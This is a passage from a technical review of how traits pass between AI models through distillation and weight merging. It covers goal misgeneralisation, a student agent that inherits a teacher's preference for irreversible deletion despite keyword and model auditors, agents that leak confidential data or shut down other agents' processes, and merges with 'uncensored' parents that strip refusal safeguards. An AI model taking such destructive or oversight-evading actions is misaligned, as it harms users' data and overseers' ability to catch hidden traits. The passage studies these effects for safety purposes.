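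$$L_k = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k\,H(\pi_T, \pi_S), \qquad H(\pi_T, \pi_S) = -\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\log \pi_S(a \mid s)$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $H$ is the cross-entropy, and $\lambda_k$ sets the teacher's influence at update $k$. The situations come from the student's own play, and $\lambda_k$ eventually falls to zero.

The team tested this on 30 tasks in simulated 3D environments, scored so that 100 is human level. A small teacher scored 39.7, and a large student trained without a teacher scored 51.9. When $\lambda_k$ stayed at 1, the large student stopped improving near its teacher's level, at 41.2. When $\lambda_k$ fell from 1 to zero over the first 2 billion of 10 billion frames, the student reached 60.8. Lowering $\lambda_k$ from 2 to zero over 4 billion frames made the teacher's influence stronger and longer, but the student scored only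 50.3, slightly worse than with no teacher.

Copying actions can also lead a student to develop some of the abilities behind them. In one maze task, the agent had to remember the layout after the software moved it to a new starting point. A student trained from scratch on all the tasks never learned to do this, but a kickstarted student did, because it had to remember the maze to predict the teacher's moves. Its teachers supplied only action probabilities.

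Kickstarting should weaken inherited habits that reduce the student's reward, since reward alone guides the last part of training, but it may not weaken habits that don't affect the reward. For example, if deleting a file and archiving it both complete the task, training on reward does not discourage deleting. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes a related method for language models that weights each teacher action by how much it would raise the expected final reward if the student took that action and then finished the task alone. In principle, this method gives no weight to a habit that doesn't affect the reward.

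### The coin at the end of the level

The same actions can serve different goals, so a student can copy a teacher perfectly from data that doesn't determine which goal it should pursue. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. It still played skilfully but apparently pursued the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*.

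Now suppose a student copies this agent's play on the original levels. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end would play these levels in the same way, so for any set of demonstrations $D$,

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{coin})}{P(D \mid \text{end})} = 1$$

When the coin is always at the right end of the level, a million demonstrations give the student no more evidence than one about whether the goal is to reach the coin or to move right. Which goal the student learns then depends on its own learning tendencies. The original agent faced the same ambiguity and learned to move right, apparently because that was easier to learn, and a student that sees the same images would probably do the same. If the teacher also plays levels with the coin elsewhere, or scores the student's play on them, the student gets direct evidence for the wrong goal, and copying the teacher more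 accurately makes the student worse.

An agent that isn't seeking the coin might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, and a student that copied only the agent's actions would have evidence of just one.

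### How many demonstrations would tell the goals apart

A tester could watch the teacher play levels with the coin in random places. One collected coin proves little, because an agent heading for the end often runs into the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin on 59% of such levels without seeking it out. If an end-seeking agent has this chance on every level, the probability that it collects all $k$ coins is

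$$0.59^k$$

An end-seeking teacher has a 7% chance of getting the coin in all of five levels and a 4% chance in all of six. Six demonstrations in which the teacher always gets the coin would therefore be enough to reject the end-seeking explanation at the usual 5% threshold, and nine at 1%. A miss is more informative, because a teacher that runs past a coin it could easily have reached is probably not after the coin. An end-seeking teacher has a 96% chance of missing at least one coin in six levels. A tester who can put the coin well off the direct route may need only one or two levels.

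Teaching the right goal takes more examples than recognising it, and the examples have to come from a teacher that has the right goal. The available figures are for reinforcement learning, where the reward takes the teacher's place. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. That would be 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000, the number used in *CoinRun*, though a smaller share might also have worked. The moved coins may not have to be spread across the whole level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

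*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels, where the right and wrong goals conflict, may have no effect. With total rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the reward on such a level by at most 1. If these levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, the average reward falls by at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. In experiments with simple mazes, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be informative in two environments, and 1% in a third, to avoid learning the wrong goal.

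Imitation could dilute the evidence further, because its loss averages over single actions. If the coin is moved in 2% of demonstrations and the detour takes up 5% of the steps in those demonstrations, the two goals lead to different actions at one step in a thousand.

### Right actions for the wrong reasons

A student can also go wrong even when the teacher is good. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a good driver, the light predicts braking well, so a student may learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the student brakes, so the student doesn't brake for a pedestrian. This kind of mistake is called *causal confusion*. A student that can't see the dashboard has to pay attention to the pedestrian, and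 it drives better.

Testing on more recordings will not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. If a driver's action is the same as the previous one 95% of the time, a student that always repeats the last action will be right 95% of the time and will never pull away from a stop. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared a student given the car's recent path with one that was not. The first predicted recorded actions better, but it drove only 54% as far and had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4 for the second.

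Their remedy was to train one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the right subset, either by asking the expert what it would do in selected situations or by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the rewards.

Causal confusion is still a common problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including robot models that tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignored their instructions. The only general fix so far is to consult the expert throughout training, which is resource-intensive. Otherwise, each case has needed its own fix.

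On-policy distillation makes this kind of consultation easy when the teacher is a model. The student that watches the dashboard would encounter a pedestrian while the dashboard light was off, and the teacher would give a high probability to braking. But this method would not correct a wrong goal in the teacher. The CoinRun teacher, for example, would give a high probability to running past the coin.

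### Whether a wrong goal has passed between agents

No published experiment appears to have traced a wrong goal from a teacher to a student through training. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning and did not train students on the agents' play, so the claim that a student would also head for the end of the level is an inference. The inference is fairly safe if the teacher's demonstrations include levels where the coin is away from the end, because an accurate copy would have to run past the coin, but it is less safe if every demonstration leaves the teacher's goal ambiguous.

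A wrong goal can pass from one agent's transcript to another agent without any training. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise a simulated fund's profit while other messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gave in, but newer models kept pursuing profit for all 30 steps. When the newer models had to continue from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had given in, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted towards the emissions goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to pursuing profit. The models' weights didn't change, so a fresh conversation would presumably remove the effect, but transcripts like these could still end up in training data.

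Two training experiments come close. Dubiński and colleagues used numbers to pass on chess cheating, which involved a series of actions but could be a habit. In Tang and Yen's experiments, the teacher's attitude to harm affected the student's choices between a business objective and people's safety, even when the teacher only scored the student's own answers. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. The rate with the unmodified teacher was 35.5%, so only the harm-accepting teacher made a difference for this student. In the main experiment, students that learned from the harm-avoiding teacher's text also gave up more business gains when only property was at risk. They may have become more cautious in general without acquiring a goal of protecting people.

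### An agent taught to delete

Dang and colleagues tested whether a preference for irreversible actions, such as deleting a file when archiving it would do, passes from one agent to another through harmless work. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account, until it chose deletion on more than 80% of similar tasks. This was the teacher.
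2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories and producing reports. The menu of tools included destructive ones, but no task called for them.
3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove", "clean" or "drop".
4. They trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining plans. On average there were 145 of these, with about 1,600 words in total.
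5. They gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, with four destructive and ten neutral tools. They recorded its first substantive choice and ignored any steps that only gathered information.

Over 1,500 trials, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The student only wrote a plan in this test, so no files were affected. In a second test, the software carried out each tool call and returned the result, for up to eight turns. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

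### What the controls take away

Training on a few short plans might make any agent hasty. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher fine-tuned on random harmless tasks. The other, the *format-matched control*, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format but with a reversible action in place of each destructive one.

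| Model | Destructive first choice in a plan | Destructive first choice when tools run | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the headline difference of 34.3 points does not come from a preference for deletion, since the random-task control rose by 15.2 points without one. Dang and colleagues attribute the control's rise to style. The fine-tuned teachers wrote plans of about ten words that went straight to a single tool, while the original model wrote about 65 words and used three or four tools. Students that picked up the short style committed to an action at once, and sometimes that action was destructive.

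Once the agents could investigate without penalty, both controls chose destruction first about as rarely as the untrained model. The student of the deleting teacher still did so 20 points more often than the format-matched control. That 20-point difference is a better estimate of the inherited preference than 34.3 points. The student's episodes also ended in destruction 27.5 points more often than the untrained model's and 22.7 points more often than the format-matched control's.

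The number of neutral tools available also matters. With only one, the untrained model already chose destruction 77% of the time in the planning test, and the student 83%. With ten, the rates were 1.4% and 37.1%, so a test that gave the agent few alternatives would have missed most of the effect.

### How much three training runs can show

The 35.5% is an average over three runs, whose students chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. The lowest figure is barely above the format-matched control's average. If each run counts as one observation, the standard error is about 15 points and the 95% confidence interval extends from 0% to 99%. Dang and colleagues report that all three students differ significantly from the untrained model, but those tests compare answers from these particular students, so they don't show what another run would produce.

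Other results make it unlikely that the whole effect is luck. Across five pairings of Llama and Qwen models, 12 of 15 students exceeded their untrained versions, and so did every student in tests of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. However, these comparisons also include any general effect of the training. The team also notes that the effects are smaller than in its first evaluation, which used only 20 tasks. In a more realistic command-line benchmark, the student showed a related bias on only 2 of 26 tasks, and the team doesn't base its claim on that result.

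### The auditor that found almost nothing

The most destructive student was the one whose data the keyword filter had cut the most, from 400 plans to 64. The least destructive student had 245 plans left. A high rejection rate may therefore be a sign of a strongly biased teacher, and a developer who looked only at the plans that passed would miss it. The effect doesn't require heavy filtering, though, because the larger models' students still changed even though the filter kept most of their data.

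Dang and colleagues then added a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, as an auditor. They told it to reject any plan that hinted at getting rid of something, and to reject plans when in doubt. In a small trial it rejected all five destructive plans and accepted all three harmless ones. On the real data it removed one plan, which called a tool named "purge_records" that the keyword filter had missed. The new students averaged 41.8%, so the audit had not reduced the effect. In the run that lost the plan, the figure rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, which reflects unstable training more than the plan's removal.

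An auditor reading one plan at a time may have had nothing else to find. The deleting teacher's remaining plans used slightly less consequential tools than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more careful. The researchers could not identify what carried the preference. They suggest training may move the student's weights towards the teacher's, much as the first-step theorem for subliminal learning describes.

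### Another model family, and a trigger that did not pass

That explanation depends on a shared starting point, so it would not cover transfer to another model family. Qwen2.5-7B students of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in an average of 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% before training. The three students' rates were 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one became less destructive. The control students were all Llama models, and the rate for the random-task control rose by more than the 9.3-point average increase in the Qwen students. This result is therefore weak evidence that the preference itself transferred between families.

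A conditional version of the policy did not transfer even between Llama models. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to choose destruction only when a particular phrase was present. Across three runs, the teacher did so in 18%, 35% and 64% of trials with the phrase, and in 6% to 12% of trials without it. The phrase changed its students' rate by no more than one percentage point. Because the teacher had learned the condition imperfectly, this result doesn't show that conditional policies can't transfer. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer the rule about answering in French after a female name, but their teacher followed its rule far more reliably and supplied far more data.

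The inherited preference for deletion looks more like a habit than a goal. When the instructions prohibited destruction, the students nearly always complied, with destructive rates of 0% to 3% in almost every test and 14.1% in one. Dang and colleagues did not test whether a student would look for another way to destroy a file if the usual tool failed.

### Removing harmful steps from longer transcripts

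Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 transcripts written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with several tool calls. In them, an agent doing ordinary work also took harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's process. After training, Llama leaked confidential information in 24.9% of trials of a contrived office scenario, up from 4.6%. When Gemini removed the harmful steps from the transcripts before training, the rate was still 24.6%.

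Here too, much of the increase also appeared in a control. Transcripts that Gemini had written as harmless from the start raised leaking to 15.5%, so about half of the rise did not depend on any request for harmful behaviour. Harmless transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same tasks gave 11.0%, and a public collection of tool-use examples gave 7.3%. Dixit tested one student model with a single prompt for this scenario, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

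Other experiments suggest that agent training can weaken safeguards without a harmful teacher. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless programming data raised its success rate on a set of ordinary tasks by 33%, but also raised the success rate of attacks that asked for harmful code by 28%.

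## Merging weights: the procedures and what the merged model inherits

Merging leaves no data to filter, so to learn what a merged model has inherited, a developer must test it, test its parents or examine their weights. The merging formulas also allow some predictions, because they differ in how much of a change they keep when only one parent has it.

### Averaging, interpolation and task arithmetic

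Plain averaging takes the mean of the $n$ parents' weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i$$

Interpolation gives two parents unequal shares, producing $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$, where $\alpha$ is the second parent's share. SLERP, a popular variant, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. But in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a small Gemma model whose weights pointed in so nearly the same direction that SLERP reduced to ordinary interpolation.

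Task arithmetic works with the parents' task vectors, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$, and adds them to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the merge, and $\lambda = 1/n$ gives the plain average again. Developers can also give each parent its own coefficient. A negative coefficient subtracts what that parent learned, which is useful for removing a behaviour.

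### TIES and DARE

Averaging can weaken a useful change. If one parent raised a weight by 0.4 and another left it alone, the average change is only 0.2, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method with three steps to reduce both problems:

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
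2. **Choose a sign.** For each weight, add up the parents' remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. **Average the agreeing entries.** Take the mean of the changes that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros and changes in the other direction.

If $\hat\tau_i^p$ is parent $i$'s trimmed change to weight $p$, and $A^p$ is the set of parents whose change has the chosen sign, the merged change is

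$$\tau^p = \frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i \in A^p}\hat\tau_i^p, \qquad \theta^p_{\text{merged}} = \theta^p_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau^p$$

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, so the expected change stays the same. At $p = 0.9$, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The developer then merges the resulting vectors using another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES. Dropping 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, had little effect on the skills of models that had gone through ordinary SFT.

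The best method for preserving skills depends on the parent models and the settings. In tests by Yadav and colleagues on the language model T5-large, specialists averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. Merging them into one model gave average scores of 59.6 with plain averaging, 73.3 with task arithmetic and 76.9 with TIES. But in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models, and only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than all its parents, with an average gain generally below 1%.

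TIES stayed close to the base model in that study, perhaps because of the settings. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the original paper's TIES formula, which divides by the number of agreeing parents. Hitit and colleagues give a formula that divides by the total number of parents, and they used a strength of 0.1. With that formula and strength, a change made by only one of 12 parents would enter the merged model at less than 1% of its original size. It therefore helps to check which version of TIES the software implements.

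### Why the parents need a common base model

Two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. Suppose a network computes $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$. In one copy, the first unit handles $x_1$ and has an output weight of 1, while the second handles $x_2$ and has an output weight of −1. Another copy swaps the units, so its output weights are −1 and 1. Both copies compute the function exactly, but averaging their weights makes both output weights zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

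Models fine-tuned from the same base usually avoid this problem because they share their early training, so the same unit does much the same job in each. Yadav and colleagues cite an experiment in which averaging networks trained completely separately caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy. Researchers have developed ways to reorder one network's units to match another's before merging, but most language model merges don't need this because the models share a base.

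Even then, the parents' weights can differ too much to merge well. Yu, Yu and colleagues found that SFT typically changed each weight by less than 0.002. After further pretraining, which changed some weights by about 0.03, DARE no longer worked. The parents should also use the same chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

### Merging a maths model with an unsafe one

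Suppose a base model has three weights that matter, and the second, with a value of 1.0, represents its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A maths model has the task vector $(0.4, 0, -0.1)$. An unsafe model, trained to stop refusing, has the task vector $(0.1, -0.6, 0.1)$. For TIES, assume trimming keeps only the largest change in each vector.

| Method | Merged change | Refusal after merging |
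|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (0.25, −0.3, 0) | 0.7 |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.4 | (0.2, −0.24, 0) | 0.76 |
| Task arithmetic, strength 1 | (0.5, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 |
| TIES, strength 0.5 | (0.2, −0.3, 0) | 0.7 |
| TIES, strength 1 | (0.4, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 |

Averaging halves the unsafe model's effect on refusal. TIES at full strength preserves all of it, because only the unsafe model changed that weight and the formula leaves the maths model's zero out of the average. The developer may want that zero to mean "leave refusal as it was", but TIES treats it as no information. The same rule preserves the maths model's full 0.4, so it keeps useful and harmful changes alike. With the formula that divides by all parents, full-strength TIES would leave refusal at 0.7.

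DARE adds chance to the result. At a drop rate of 0.5, the unsafe model's change of −0.6 becomes either 0 or −1.2, so averaging afterwards leaves refusal at either 1.0 or 0.4. The expected value is still 0.7. Refusal in a real model depends on a great many weights, and most of this luck averages out. If $m$ changes contribute equally, the standard deviation of their combined effect, as a fraction of that effect, is

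$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,m}}$$

which is 3% for a drop rate of 0.9 and 10,000 changes. Random dropping is therefore an unreliable way to get rid of a trait.

### One unsafe parent

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, appears to be the first systematic study of safety in merged models. The researchers merged safety-trained chat models with specialist models that had weaker safeguards, then gave the merged models 1,733 unsafe prompts. The safety score is the percentage of answers that a classifier judged safe. The table shows the results with TIES.

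| Parents | Parents' safety | Settings from a manual search | Automatic search for skill | Automatic search for skill and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH (science) | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM (biomedicine) | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

When the automatic search scored merges only on skill, those that included Mistral were less safe than their least safe parent. Nothing in that score penalized settings that weakened the safeguards. A developer who tries many merges and picks the one with the best benchmark score is running the same kind of search by hand.

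Hammoud and colleagues remedied this by treating safety as another skill. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, collected refusals from whichever parents refused, and added these examples to the data that guided the search. In two-parent merges, accuracy in the specialist subject also rose slightly, from 52.0% to 54.2% for science and from 73.2% to 73.6% for biomedicine. In the Llama merge, 200 examples of each kind were enough for a safety score of 95.6.

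The search can only combine safeguards that the parents have, so it needs at least one parent that refuses reliably. The Mistral merges it produced also scored well below Mistral's own 91.5.

### Strength matters more than method

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared 120 merged models, one for every combination of three chat models, two added parents, four merging methods and five strengths. The added parent was either a maths specialist or an "uncensored" version of the chat model with its tendency to refuse removed. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed.

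| Chat model | Harmful answers before merging | With the maths parent | With the uncensored parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | Above 48% | Up to about 65% |

For Qwen and Llama, harmful answers rose steadily with the strength given to the uncensored parent. At any one strength, the four methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. With 400 prompts and a true rate of 20%, one measurement has a standard error of 2 points, so some of that difference could be noise. The apparent improvement from the maths parent was mostly a scoring error involving copyrighted text. Mistral, which started with weak safeguards, lost some of them even when the added parent was harmless.

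The chat models also passed on weaknesses that ordinary prompts did not reveal. A merge of Gemma 2 9B with a maths specialist gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, but to 60% when testers added publicly known jailbreak wording. Gemma's rate with that wording was 64% before merging, so the merged model inherited the weakness from it. Merges of the Qwen models showed a similar gap, while a merge of Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers to 14% of requests in both tests.

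Ma, Shi and colleagues also tried to identify dangerous parents from their weights alone. They subtracted an uncensored model from its original to find the directions associated with refusal, then measured how much of each parent's task vector lay in those directions. The fraction was about 0.99 for the uncensored parent and 0.001 for the maths one. The first figure is high partly because the directions came from that same model. A low score doesn't show that a parent is safe. Another uncensored model, made by fine-tuning, also scored only 0.001, but merging it raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 20% to 47%.

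Testing the parents' behaviour isn't enough to show that a merged model is safe. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that someone can deliberately prepare parents that each pass safety tests but produce an unsafe model when merged. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may also accidentally develop unsafe behaviour that none of their parents had.

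### Adding more parents

The three-weight example shows one way this could happen by accident. Suppose six specialists have each lowered refusal from 1.0 to 0.9, a loss small enough that each still passes most tests. Averaging them leaves refusal at 0.9, but task arithmetic at full strength adds the six losses and lowers it to 0.4.

If instead only one of the six parents is unsafe, averaging shrinks its change of −0.6 to −0.1, so adding safe parents helps. With full-strength TIES, adding safe parents that leave that weight unchanged has no effect, and refusal stays at 0.4.

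When Hammoud and colleagues added a third parent, WizardMath, to merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH, the safety score fell from 61.6 to 49.1 in the automatic search for skill but rose from 72.7 to 76.5 with a manual search. They chose the two-parent and three-parent merges for performance on different tests, so the number of parents may not explain either change.

There is stronger evidence that each extra parent adds less skill than the last. Wang, Xu and colleagues prove this in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, and also prove that only a limited number of models can be merged successfully. A tenth specialist is therefore likely to add little skill, but it could still introduce a serious fault.

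### Lost judgement and broken text

A merged model can keep a crude safeguard and lose a more careful one. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two copies in equal shares.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
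|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models refused nearly as reliably as their refusing parent but had almost lost the ability to grade. The parents had not learned opposite things, since their task vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011). But in every layer, the refusing parent's weight changes were four to five times as large as the grading parent's. When the two parents changed a weight in opposite directions, TIES kept the refusing parent's sign 73.5% of the time.

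Size seems to be only part of the explanation. The refusing parent had been trained on far more data, so the team trained a new one on a smaller set, which made its weight changes smaller. With DARE-TIES, correct grading then rose to 20.0% and refusal fell to 29.2%, as expected if size were the cause. With the other three methods, correct grading stayed at or below 10.5%. The new parent was also worse at refusing, and the researchers had not yet tried rescaling the original task vectors to equal size. They tested only one small model, and larger models may cope better. A developer who measured only refusals would have considered all four original merges successful.

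Merging can also damage the text a model generates. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, tested task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that parts of a merged model's output could break down even when its overall performance appeared to improve. Much of the research on merging relies on multiple-choice tests, which would not reveal this.

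### Social bias in merged models

A task vector carries whatever bias its parent learned, and merging can strengthen or dilute it. *BYOL* (2026) merged models specialized in Chichewa and Māori with Google's Gemma 3 chat model. The merged models had nearly the same bias and toxicity scores as the chat model, while the specialized models alone scored worse. But all three tests were in English, so they don't show whether the merged models were biased in Chichewa or Māori.

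*DeltaMerge-LowRes* (2026) raises the related concern that when a task vector for a language is combined with one for a task, biases from the two sources can interact in ways that neither shows alone. As the researchers increased the strength of the language vector, their model falsely labelled more words as names of people, places or organisations. They warn that these errors might affect words for particular regions or groups more than others, but they did not measure this.

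Repeated averaging can also spread bias. In federated fine-tuning, many participants train their own copies of a model, and a server combines the updates and sends the result back for another round. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that the shared model could become noticeably more biased when a third of the data was biased. A more adaptive way of combining updates gave bias scores up to 15% lower than plain averaging. Bias was 5% to 7% higher when biased and neutral data were mixed than when kept separate, so screening out a few bad participants may miss much of the problem.

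### Adding safety to a specialist

Developers can also use merging to repair a model. A specialist that started from a pretrained base may never have had safety training, while another company or team has already turned the same base into a safe chat model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, proposed adding both task vectors to the base:

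$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tau_d + \tau_a$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, $\tau_d$ is the specialist's task vector and $\tau_a$, the *alignment vector*, is the chat model's task vector. They called the method MergeAlign. With a medical version of Llama 3 8B, 99.67% of the merged model's answers to unsafe prompts were safe, and it averaged 61.33 on medical tests. Safety training by fine-tuning all the specialist's weights gave 89.55% safe answers and a medical average of 58.58. Safety training with LoRA gave 81.46% and 59.75, or 86.13% and 60.29 with a better dataset. The team says that more tuning might improve the safety-trained models, so merging may have a smaller advantage than it has here.

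MergeAlign also worked for a finance model and made a programming model safer with little loss of skill. It reduced both the safety and the mathematical ability of a maths model. Using DARE to drop half of the weight changes improved both somewhat but did not solve the problem. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to small changes in the weights.

These results seem at odds with those of Hammoud and colleagues, who found that merging a biomedical specialist with Llama 3's chat model cost some safety. Part of the reason may be the model they used as the base. They calculated task vectors from the chat model instead of the pretrained one. If the specialist came directly from the pretrained model, its task vector relative to the chat model is $\tau_d - \tau_a$. Adding it at strength $\lambda$ gives

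$$\theta_0 + \tau_a + \lambda(\tau_d - \tau_a) = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\tau_d + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_a$$

At a strength of 0.5, this removes half of the alignment vector, while MergeAlign keeps all of it. The two studies used different specialists and tests, so this is unlikely to be the only reason.

### Blending with an earlier version

If fine-tuning removes some of a safe model's safeguards, the developer can interpolate between the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. According to *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), this can restore safety using only those two versions, without extra safety data.

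Blending two versions of a model is worthwhile only if the new skill fades more slowly than the damage does. If behaviour changed in exact proportion to the weights, a model halfway between the versions would recover half of the lost safety but lose half of the new skill. The best balance also depends on what the developer wants to keep. In the Chichewa experiment in *BYOL*, English performance peaked when the specialist's share was 0.3, but average performance across both languages peaked at 0.6.

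The earlier version must itself be safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two chat models back towards their pretrained bases, which had no safety training, and their scores on a test for toxic text worsened until they were close to those of the bases. Hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. Developers shouldn't rely on the paper's argument that such a blend is always at least as safe as the pretrained model, because some of Hammoud and colleagues' merges were less safe than all their parents. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) takes a merged model's upper layers from the pretrained base to make its writing more varied, and warns that the merged model may lose some of its safety behaviour.

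More selective repairs change only part of the model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers with a safety-aligned model, though this can leave biases and other faults in place. Ma, Shi and colleagues removed the part of each task vector in the directions they associated with refusal. In the three-weight example, this would turn the unsafe model's vector into $(0.1, 0, 0.1)$. In their experiments, it cut the uncensored Qwen merge's rate of harmful answers from 46% to 18%, about the rate before merging, and left its mathematics score at 80%. When the merge used the uncensored model made by fine-tuning, the rate fell only from 47% to 45%.

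### Subtracting bias and diluting backdoors

To reduce a bias by merging, a developer can first make it worse. Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, trained a copy of each of 13 models on stereotyped sentences, which gave them a task vector $\tau_b$ for the bias. They subtracted it from the original to make an inverted model, $\theta - \tau_b$, and merged that with the original in several ways. With linear interpolation, and leaving aside a small rescaling, the result is

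$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,(\theta - \tau_b) = \theta - \alpha\,\tau_b$$

Linear interpolation and SLERP reduced bias modestly on all three tests. TIES and two other methods sometimes overcorrected, making the models favour the opposite stereotype. Some scored −1 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. Methods that reduced bias more also tended to do more damage to reading comprehension and to common-sense and causal reasoning. The team considered SLERP with a moderate share of the inverted model the best compromise. In its earlier work, average performance on a set of language tests fell by only 3%, but the score on one test of grammatical judgement fell by more than 50%.

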